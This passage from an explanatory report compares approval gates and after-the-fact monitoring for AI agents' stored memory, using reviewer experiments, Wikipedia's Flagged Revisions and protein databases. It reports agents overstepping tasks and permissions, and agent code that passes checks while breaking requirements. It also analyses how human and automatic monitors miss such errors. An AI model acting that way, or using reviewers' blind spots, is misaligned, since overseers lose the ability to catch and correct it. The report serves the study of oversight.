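Munirathinam developed both memorywire and the benchmark that tests it, PurgeBench, and acknowledges this. The test is public, so others can rerun it, but it has only 30 entries, and real stores may have less reliable source labels. *MemSecBench* (2026) has 310 linked cases. Each follows a bad entry as an agent saves it, may act on it in a later task, and is asked to forget it. Testing memorywire on these cases would check its recovery tool more independently.

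### Rollback under each kind of oversight

Human-on-the-loop oversight depends on rollback because every error a supervisor finds is already live. A reviewer who rejects a false entry at an approval gate has nothing to undo, but a supervisor who finds the same entry later has to correct it, along with any entries and actions based on it.

A shop with a review gate still needs rollback for the errors the gate lets through. If the reviewer rejects 16 of the 20 false entries and approves the other four, the shop needs the same provenance, version history and decision links to clean up after those four. Staff may take longer to find them if they trust an entry because someone approved it. The gate's main advantage is that it prevents harm that rollback can't repair. If the shop discovers an error late, it can restore the rule and replace the template, but 12 customers will already have received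 the money.

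## How well human reviewers detect errors

A reviewer who rejects 16 of 20 false entries has a detection rate of 80%. In recent experiments, people overseeing AI agents generally did worse. In the largest experiment, they stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. These experiments tested oversight of commands, code and other agent actions rather than memory entries, so the rates don't apply directly to the refund note. The experiments still show why reviewers miss errors and which changes to the review process help.

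### Why an approval rate is not a detection rate

Reviewers err both by approving false entries and by rejecting correct ones. A measure of review has to count both errors, because a reviewer who rejects every entry has a detection rate of 100% but leaves the agent with no memory.

Suppose the shop's support lead reviews 100 proposed entries and approves 97. Each row below is consistent with that.

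| False entries among the 100 | False entries rejected | Correct entries rejected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 15% |

The lead in the first row did a perfect job, and the one in the second row might as well have rejected three entries at random. If $e$ is the share of proposals that are false, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the share of correct entries that the reviewer wrongly rejects, the approval rate $A$ is:

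$$A = 1 - ed - (1-e)f$$

The approval rate alone can't determine $d$, because it gives one equation with three unknowns. If the error rate $e$ is also known, $d$ is at most $(1-A)/e$, since a reviewer can't catch more errors than the number of entries they reject. For example, if an audit finds that 20% of the agent's proposals are false, a 97% approval rate means that the reviewer caught at most 15% of the false ones.

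### How often people approve agents' requests

Anthropic publishes approval rates for Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user before it runs a command or modifies a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval.

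Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe. Careful review could also produce a high rate, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were dangerous. The 39% shows that users reject some requests, but a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found an error. The 97% also leaves out decisions that users no longer make, as a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

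The same article reports a much more informative experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

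Writers on AI agents call this decline approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Part of the decline may have another cause, since testers who clicked quickly would also have reached 50 prompts sooner. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a rate of 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious, and a reviewer has less reason to stop at a plausible sentence about refunds.

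*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, under a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. The paper notes that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a prompt that reads "Save 1 new memory?" doesn't show the user what the memory contains.

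### Accepting the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. In the classic experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students operate a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who relied on the instruments alone. *Automation*, a report on the same line of research, adds that the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail.

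Researchers distinguish commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. A reviewer who approves a false entry makes the first kind of error, and a supervisor who assumes the store is fine because no alert has arrived makes the second. Automation bias probably affects approval more than monitoring, since every decision at an approval gate starts from the machine's suggestion.

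Wrong suggestions attributed to AI can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for breast imaging. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The result therefore measures how people respond to advice they attribute to AI, and a deployed tool might have a larger or smaller effect.

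The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. At many review gates, approving takes one click while correcting means rewriting the sentence, so the design favours the agent's version.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, leaving clinicians less able to notice the remaining failures. Making the agent more accurate therefore won't remove the bias. Some people also open the information that would reveal the error and still accept the wrong advice.

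### Missing errors because they are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Training doesn't prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking for road hazards.

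Part of the explanation is that attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and measured how often their minds wandered. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare targets.

A more accurate agent is still worth having, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of false entries when half the proposals are false, and 40% when only 1% are. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 false entries get past the reviewer in the first case and four in the second. But the review is less valuable in the second case, because the same 1,000 decisions stop only six false entries instead of 450.

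Loss of attention is probably a bigger problem for monitoring than for gates. A gate requires a reviewer to decide on each write, while a supervisor can scroll through a change log for an hour without deciding anything. But the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened at a gate, so requiring a decision doesn't guarantee attention. The laboratory studies also involved spotting objects in images, and reviewers comparing a sentence with a policy may lose attention at a different rate.

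### Losing the knowledge needed to intervene

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the experience they need when the automation fails. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 as the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which people who leave a task to a machine understand its current state less well and are slower or less able to take over.

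*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) shows how much a reviewer's knowledge matters. Each of 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study compared people by their existing, self-rated skill, so it doesn't show that delegation erodes skill. One person interviewed beforehand did feel that their coding had become rusty.

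In one of the defects, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them when it totalled a member's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have revealed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they obtained evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and misread it in five of those. The refund note needs an equally specific test, such as the question about day 45.

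Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect. Those who missed one still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time spent was a better guide, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

Losing track of what an agent has stored is a bigger problem for people who monitor it than for people who approve each entry. A support lead who approves each entry sees the agent's memory grow, while one who steps in after three quiet months has to work out what it contains before correcting it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In the study, 16 people used both a baseline agent and a spreadsheet agent that paused at each significant step. With the pauses, participants understood the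 result better and caught errors that they would have missed in the finished spreadsheet. The sample was small, and the researchers had built the tool themselves.

### What a reviewer needs

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe fieldwork with a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents perform ordinary research tasks. They argue that effective oversight requires people to know what the system can and can't do, observe its actions, control its behaviour, and intervene in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

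In one of their cases, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within tolerance, so the run looked successful. When the team reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The refund note has the same flaw of generalizing from one case to a group. The lead researcher called the fly result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". If the agent had saved its procedure for later use, a reviewer who checked only the numbers would have approved a method that fails whenever the chosen fly is unusual.

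Another case concerned labels for whether a fly's leg was planted or swinging. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher's quick check for bigger mistakes was to plot the left and right legs and see whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks, but a one-frame shift could pass that check too.

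To assess the refund note, the reviewer has to know that managers grant exceptions and that agents overgeneralise from them. Passi and Singh observe that builders tend to supply buttons for intervening but neglect the knowledge and observation reviewers need, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did. Their fieldwork doesn't measure detection rates, but it helps explain why reviewers so often press "approve".

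### Who the reviewer is

"A human in the loop" could be the end user, the operator who runs the system, or an expert in the subject. Each can judge different things about the refund entry.

| Reviewer | Can judge | Could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Whether they asked on day 60 and got the money | Whether the shop's limit is 30 or 60 days |
| The operator | Whether the entry rests on one session and replaced an older rule | Whether a manager has changed the policy |
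| The manager responsible for refunds | Whether the policy allows 60 days | Whether other entries repeat the error |

Medical research supports giving the decision to someone who knows the subject. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. It also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. Expertise does not guarantee a correct decision, since even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

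The operator contributes most before any entry exists. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing agents by setting limits before they write a prompt, and continue by planning the work with the agent. At the shop, the operator could bar the agent from changing policy entries and require every proposal to include its source conversation. The manager would then decide whether the claim is true.

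### Does approval become a formality?

The argument against approval gates is that reviewers approve nearly everything, pay less attention as the day goes on and feel confident whether or not they have found the error. If so, a gate delays correct entries, stops few false ones and leaves the reviewer to blame for the rest. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for failures that others shaped. Careful review also has a drawback. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely turns its user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

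The experiments support much of this objection for gates that show a short prompt and require a click. Whether it holds for gates in general depends on how much a better design can raise the detection rate.

Asking people for approval less often, which should help if they tire of prompts, did not help in a direct test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the required actions.

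Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of the rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were prompted about. In a third group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and prompted people about the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the people who were prompted about all 18 actions.

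Fewer prompts therefore meant fewer decisions, but people were no more careful about the ones that remained. The simulated day may have been too short to show the full benefit, since its 18 actions are well below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst. The choice of which writes to send for review also depends partly on cost.

**Evidence beside the claim.** Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers and 960 decisions in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks harmless but contains the raw invoice rows. As with the refund note, the reviewer can recognise the problem only if they know what happened earlier. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

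| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

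From the first screen to the last, the detection rate rose from 45% to 76%, but reviewers took twice as long and rejected a few more legitimate requests. Most of the gain came from showing more information. Organising it better may have helped further, but the 95% interval for that last step runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens. This is a concern for anyone reviewing a summary of earlier summaries.

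Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe. All four detection rates would probably be lower in a store where 1% of writes are false, because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect). Reviewers also need to see the source itself as evidence. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, adding an AI system's rationale for its answer doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

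**Seeded errors.** A team can measure a reviewer's detection rate, which an approval rate can't show, by adding known false entries to the review queue and counting how many the reviewer rejects. The vendor did this with the dangerous commands. Software has to remove each test entry after the decision so that none reaches the live store if approved. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 88%. The estimate applies only to errors that resemble the seeded ones, and it will be too high if those are easier to spot than real errors.

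Seeding is less reliable as a way of keeping people alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Only one worked, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

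Any benefit from seeing a failure may also be brief. In the programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people. Participants improved from 28% to 51% between the two halves of the session, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice could explain some of that improvement, but telling reviewers which seeded errors they missed takes little effort and seems worth trying.

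When either of two independent reviewers can reject an entry, fewer false entries get through, but more correct ones are rejected. If each reviewer misses 40% of false entries and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. If each also wrongly rejects 5% of correct entries, and those mistakes are unrelated too, together they will reject almost 10% of the correct entries.

Reviewers tend to miss the same errors, though. In Wolfe and colleagues' tests, having two people search together was one of six remedies that failed. The second reviewer should at least decide before seeing the first one's decision. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers and an automatic check also tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The check missed 116 of 1,053. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught six. Adding the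 testers to the check would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A program may also be a poor second reviewer for an entry like the refund note. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic's staff examined, the check detected the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for more than it covered. The shop's agent made the same mistake when it turned one approved refund into a 60-day rule. A second reviewer, human or automatic, should therefore compare the note with both the conversation it came from and the shop's published policy.

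## Evidence from knowledge bases that have used both

Most experiments on reviewers last a few hours. Wikipedia's record is much longer. Several of its language editions relied on monitoring for years before adding an approval gate, and one edition removed the gate and later restored it. Protein databases have kept expert-reviewed entries alongside computer-annotated ones since the 1990s. Although these systems aren't agent memory, they show how both kinds of oversight work when thousands of changes arrive and reviewers have other work.

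### How Flagged Revisions works

German Wikipedia first used Flagged Revisions, the software behind Wikipedia's approval gate, in 2008. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual set-up, which divides editors into trusted and untrusted users. A trusted user's edit appears at once, while an untrusted user's edit waits in a queue. Readers see the last approved version until a reviewer approves the edit, reverts it, or corrects and publishes it. People without accounts always count as untrusted. Those with accounts earn trust automatically, which on German Wikipedia takes at least 300 edits and 30 edit comments.

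The same article can therefore have a human in the loop for one edit and on the loop for the next. A shop that copied this design might let the refund manager's changes take effect immediately but hold the agent's changes until someone approves them.

Communities can also choose which articles the gate covers. German Wikipedia uses it on nearly all its articles. English Wikipedia uses a version called Pending Changes on only about 0.06%, according to Bayer and Clayoquot's *Explaining the disappointing history of Flagged Revisions*.

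### What changed when 17 editions added the gate

Tran and colleagues compared the 12 months before and after 17 language editions adopted Flagged Revisions. They used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a change and tests whether the level or slope shifts afterwards:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_w(\text{wiki}\times t) + \beta_1 F + \beta_2 (F\times t) + \varepsilon$$

$Y$ is a monthly measure, such as the number of edits, and $t$ is the month relative to adoption. $F$ is 0 before adoption and 1 after it. The coefficients $\beta_w$ give each edition its own trend, $\beta_1$ is the immediate jump, $\beta_2$ is the change in slope, and $\varepsilon$ is the error term. The researchers expressed each measure in standard deviations of that edition's monthly figures, so that German Wikipedia would not outweigh much smaller editions.

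The table gives the immediate jump, $\beta_1$.

| Monthly measure | Editors without accounts | First-time registered editors | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible edits that someone later rejected | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| All rejected edits | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits rejected | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.33 |
| Number of edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The large drop in the first row is partly due to how the gate works. The measure counts edits that readers could see and that an editor later reverted. With the gate on, readers never see an edit that a reviewer reverts from the queue, so it isn't counted. The count therefore falls even if reviewers are no better at recognising bad edits than before. Edits that nobody reviews aren't counted either, so a gate with no reviewers would also do very well on this measure.

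The result is still informative. If reviewers had approved everything by habit, other editors would have reverted many of those edits after publication, and the count would have stayed high. But the figures from before and after adoption both omit false statements that no editor noticed. The 60-day refund note could easily be such an error.

In the other three rows, only two figures are statistically significant at the 5% level. People without accounts made fewer edits (p = 0.003), and reviewers rejected fewer of them in total (p = 0.008). The researchers also applied a stricter threshold of 0.00625 to allow for multiple tests. They write that the fall in edits does not meet it, although their reported p-value does. The share of edits rejected did not change detectably in any group, so there is no good evidence that the prospect of review made people write better edits. The method would have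 detected a jump of 0.4 standard deviations at least 80% of the time, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

To see whether the gate drove newcomers away, the researchers examined nearly two million new editors who arrived within 90 days of the change. Newcomers returned slightly less often once the gate was on. Among registered newcomers whose first edits were not published, the modeled return rate was 67% before the gate and about 2% lower after it.

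Installing the software also had the unplanned effect of sending edits by untrusted users to the queue, however old they were, and reviewers reverted many of them that month. Some had presumably been live for a long time, which suggests that monitoring had missed errors that reviewers recognised once they had to decide. A shop that adds a gate to an existing memory should therefore review the old entries too, since a gate that checks only new writes would leave an earlier refund error in place.

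### Hungarian Wikipedia's trial without the gate

Hungarian Wikipedia began testing the opposite change on 9 April 2018, after almost ten years with the gate. It showed readers the latest version of every article and kept Flagged Revisions only to coordinate the volunteers who check edits. The community's evaluation is in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Analyze effect of huwiki FlaggedRevs configuration change on problematic edits*.

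Edits by people without accounts rose by about 33%. The share that a classifier rated as probably damaging rose from about 32% to 35%. Each month, patrolling volunteers had to deal with roughly 500 more acts of vandalism and 800 more well-meant edits that needed fixing, and the encyclopedia gained about 2,000 more useful edits. The analysis found no effect on whether new editors stayed.

The rise in edits is consistent with the drop in edits that Tran and colleagues found when other editions added the gate. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the round numbers, because the number of contributors seems to have started growing before the switch, and a participant in the discussion doubted how much of the growth the switch had caused. The classifier's ratings were also only estimates of quality.

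Without the gate, the wiki gained three useful edits for every two bad ones, but readers could see the bad ones until somebody fixed them. The community voted to bring the gate back. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Revert FlaggedRevs changes on the Hungarian Wikipedia*, developers restored it on 10 December 2020, 32 months into a trial that was supposed to last six. A follow-up Phabricator task to do the same analysis for the return to approval was still open in March 2026.

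### How long edits wait for approval

The time edits wait for review varies widely between Wikipedia editions. Tran and colleagues reported that German Wikipedia had 19,994 users with review rights and a median delay of two hours for edits by people without accounts, while Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 such users and a median delay of more than 13 days.

More recent figures in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Baseline* suggest that a single median is a poor description of either queue.

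| Measure | German Wikipedia | Russian Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Active reviewers in an average month, 2023 | 2,472 | 752 |
| Median wait for edits reviewed in 2023 | 3.9 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Edits waiting on 15 February 2024 | 6,937 | 372,266 |
| Median age of the waiting edits | 9 days | 1 year 9 months |

The median wait for reviewed edits was almost the same in the two editions, but the Russian queue was more than 50 times as long, and half of the edits in it were at least 21 months old. The median leaves out edits still waiting for review, so it can stay low while the backlog grows. A team that runs an approval gate should report the number and age of undecided proposals along with the time reviewers take to decide.

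The number of people with review rights is also a poor measure of reviewing capacity. In 2023, German Wikipedia had only about one active reviewer for every eight people Tran and colleagues had counted with review rights. The median Russian reviewer handled 33 edits and the median German reviewer handled seven, so the Russian backlog doesn't seem to come from idle reviewers.

Edits tend to get a decision either quickly or very late. An editor quoted in *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to differences in how volunteers review. Some skim hundreds or thousands of pages for obvious vandalism, while others carefully check the few they follow. If the first group misses an edit on an obscure article, the edit may wait a long time for someone in the second group. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, the median wait for pages in the queue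 was 27 days, but 5% had waited at least 170 days.

Long waits for approval also delay later edits. If an untrusted user changes an article and a trusted user then edits that version, readers don't see the trusted edit either, because it builds on unapproved text. The public version grows more outdated as unpublished edits accumulate. In a shop's knowledge base, the agent's unapproved rewording of the refund entry could hold back the manager's correction. The software can avoid this by applying the manager's change to the live entry and asking the agent to propose its rewording again.

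Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement* reports that even on German and Polish Wikipedia, which have many reviewers, a noticeable share of edits were unreviewed despite having an elevated risk of needing to be reverted. Monitoring also leaves edits unreviewed. On Swedish Wikipedia, where edits normally go live at once, 68% of the edits from October 2024 had received no review, though most of these were low-risk.

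### Why new deployments stopped in 2017

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, stopped installing Flagged Revisions on more editions in 2017, even though the measured benefit was large and the measured harm was small. For the 2024 study, Tran and colleagues analysed 67 documents, mostly discussions among editors, and interviewed seven people who knew the system well.

One reason was that the evidence came too late. The quantitative study appeared five years after the halt, and an interviewee from the Foundation's moderation-tools team who had looked for the numbers behind the decision found only "a feeling it's bad". In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Understanding the usage and impact of the Flagged Revisions extension*, the staff member who proposed a new study said the Foundation had theorised that hiding edits slowed the growth of new editors. As far as this person could tell, it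 had never justified the halt with solid data. The study that followed in 2025 interviewed six experienced editors about their work, so it could not settle how the gate affects newcomers.

The software was also hard to maintain. Contractors and developers at the German Wikimedia chapter built it, volunteers inherited the code, and by the time of the interviews one person was looking after it. Indonesian Wikipedia voted in 2017 to use the gate more sparingly, but the change did not take effect until 2021, after developers understood what the community wanted.

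Many editors objected on principle to Flagged Revisions, which created a class of reviewers on a site where almost anyone could previously edit almost anything. Some feared that reviewers would block changes they disliked. German Wikipedia still voted 905 to 362 to keep the system.

The objection most relevant to stored knowledge is that review takes too much labour. English Wikipedians concluded in 2009 that they didn't have enough people to review edits to all their articles. Bayer and Clayoquot argue that the 2024 study underplays this problem because it treats backlogs as a technical challenge and implies, without explaining how, that someone can solve it. They also note that six of the study's seven interviewees worked for the Foundation. None of the outcomes in the 2022 study measured how many hours reviewers spent, so despite its favourable results, review could still require more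 work than a community can supply.

Reviewers also disagreed about what approval meant. Some thought they should stop only obvious vandalism, while others wanted an approved article to be entirely correct. One English Wikipedia editor asked whether a reviewer who sees a scandalous claim cited to an offline book has to check that the book exists. If the standard is only "no obvious vandalism", the sentence "the refund window is 60 days" passes. A shop needs to tell reviewers whether they are certifying that an entry is well-formed, that it matches its source, or that it states current policy.

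Rejections can be equally hard to interpret, because a gate can reject many proposals without stopping many false statements. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also holds edits by newer users for approval. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) examined 3.9 million of these suggestions, including a sample of rejected ones that were classified by hand. In that sample, the most common reason for rejection, at 36%, was that the edit made only minor formatting changes, and another 20% misused the edit box to ask questions or leave comments.

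### Reviewed and unreviewed protein entries

Protein databases are closer to agent memory in one respect, because software writes most of their entries. UniProt, a large public database of proteins, has two sections. Expert curators write or check the entries in Swiss-Prot, using published research. Programs annotate the entries in TrEMBL, which become public without a curator's review. When a curator reviews a TrEMBL entry, it moves to Swiss-Prot. The site labels every entry as reviewed or unreviewed, so readers can search only the reviewed ones.

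In *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), Schnoes, Brown and colleagues compared error rates in Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL and two other large collections. They checked whether proteins labelled as members of 37 enzyme families, whose functions were well established by experiment, had the features those functions require. In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three databases, average rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six broader groups the families belonged to. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels in at least one database were wrong.

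Most of the errors were overpredictions, in which the label gave a more specific function than the evidence supported. The refund note is a similar overgeneralisation. Errors in protein databases can also spread as a false memory does. To label a new protein, a program finds a known protein with a similar sequence and copies its label. If the first label is wrong, the copy is likely to be wrong too, and a later program may copy it again. Schnoes and colleagues found that misannotation in the GenBank NR database had increased between 1993 and 2005.

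These historical rates don't describe the databases today. The comparison also overstates what review alone achieves, because curators tend to choose well-studied proteins, which are easier to label correctly. Still, the gap was very large, and the curators had time to read the evidence for each entry, whereas approvers of agents' commands often didn't.

That care limits how much they can cover. In early 2025, Swiss-Prot had about 570,000 entries and TrEMBL about 250 million, or more than 400 unreviewed entries for every reviewed one. To cover more entries, UniProt's curators write rules that specify when the software may assign a particular function. An expert can then check one rule instead of thousands of entries, and correcting a rule updates the entries that depend on it the next time the software runs. A bad rule affects just as many entries, so the rules need especially careful review.

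A shop could use the labels without building a full gate. Its agent might use unreviewed notes to draft a reply but only reviewed entries to authorise a payment. The 60-day sentence would then be live and searchable but could not trigger a refund until someone had checked it. The shop shouldn't rely on the model to respect the label, since the payment tool itself can refuse a request that cites an unreviewed rule.

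### Grokipedia, where a model reviews people's edits

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, reverses the usual roles of people and AI. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports that xAI's language model, Grok, both generates and revises the articles. Readers can't edit them but can suggest corrections.

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model also decides whether to accept those suggestions and writes an explanation of each decision. A reader who spots an error is therefore neither in the loop nor on it. If the shop's memory worked this way, the support lead could report the 60-day rule as false, but a model would decide whether to accept the report.

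Hadad and colleagues studied which Wikipedia articles Grokipedia included and which it rewrote. Shortly after launch, Grokipedia had nearly 900,000 articles, and almost all shared a title with a Wikipedia page. Grok tended to leave the most-viewed pages unchanged, and was more likely to rewrite pages with many references and pages where editors had recently reverted one another. Its rewriting was therefore concentrated on disputed subjects, where a small change of wording can matter a lot.

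In the first weeks, people who suggested edits to Grokipedia favoured lasting controversies and pages about Musk and his companies, while Wikipedia's contributors focused on people and events in the news. An organisation that relies on readers to report errors should expect similar unevenness, with many reports about a few subjects and none about most entries.

The study deliberately did not assess factual accuracy, so it gives no error detection rate for the model as a reviewer. Grokipedia shows that an organisation can run a very large reference work with automatic approval, but its first weeks do not show whether that approval catches more errors than people would.

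### What carries over to agent memory

Much of the debate about Flagged Revisions concerns volunteers' motives, which matter little for an agent. Newcomers may give up if their edits don't appear, and Hungarian Wikipedia seems to have gained contributors by showing edits at once. The possible loss of contributors was a major argument against the gate on Wikipedia, but it is a weak one for agent memory because an agent doesn't lose interest while its proposal waits. Some German Wikipedians also hoped that delay would spoil the fun for vandals. Delay can't discourage an agent's honest mistakes in this way, though someone trying to plant false memories is more like a vandal.

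Wikipedia's way of granting trust also works poorly for agents. An editor who has made 300 acceptable edits has shown some knowledge of the rules and has a reputation to lose. An agent may write 300 accurate notes about delivery addresses and then misread its first refund exception, and after a model upgrade its record partly reflects a different system's work. It makes more sense to base trust on the kind of entry and its source than on the agent's number of approved writes.

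Monitoring is weaker for agent memory than for Wikipedia because fewer people see the errors. Readers of a Wikipedia article may recognize an error and can often fix it. The main reader of an agent's memory is the agent itself, which will usually act on a false sentence, and customers see only the resulting decisions. Wikipedia's record of correcting errors after publication, including its quick removal of most hoaxes, therefore overstates how quickly a shop would find a bad note.

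The number of reviewers needed depends on the number of changes. A shop's single support lead has far fewer changes to check than Russian Wikipedia's 752 active reviewers, but software can produce proposals much faster than volunteers can type them. TrEMBL shows that automatic writing can far outpace expert review. In a small store that changes a few times a day, a reviewer could check every entry as carefully as one in Swiss-Prot, but a busy agent that saves notes after every conversation would soon create a backlog like Russian Wikipedia's.

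## Cost, delay and which changes to review

Having a person check every note before the shop's agent can use it delays correct notes as well as false ones, but if the person checks afterwards, false notes can do harm in the meantime. Which is worse depends on the note, so a shop can have some notes checked before use and others afterwards.

### When approval first is cheaper

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what the choice depends on. It assumes that the same reviewers check every change under either arrangement and catch the same share of errors.

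| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| $e$ | Chance that a change is wrong | 0.05 |
| $d$ | Detection rate | 0.7 |
| $H$ | Harm that a wrong live entry does per day | $20 or $100 |
| $T$ | Days before a reviewer checks a live entry | 3 |
| $r$ | Cost of repairing what a wrong entry caused | $40 |
| $b$ | Benefit of a correct entry per day | $2 |
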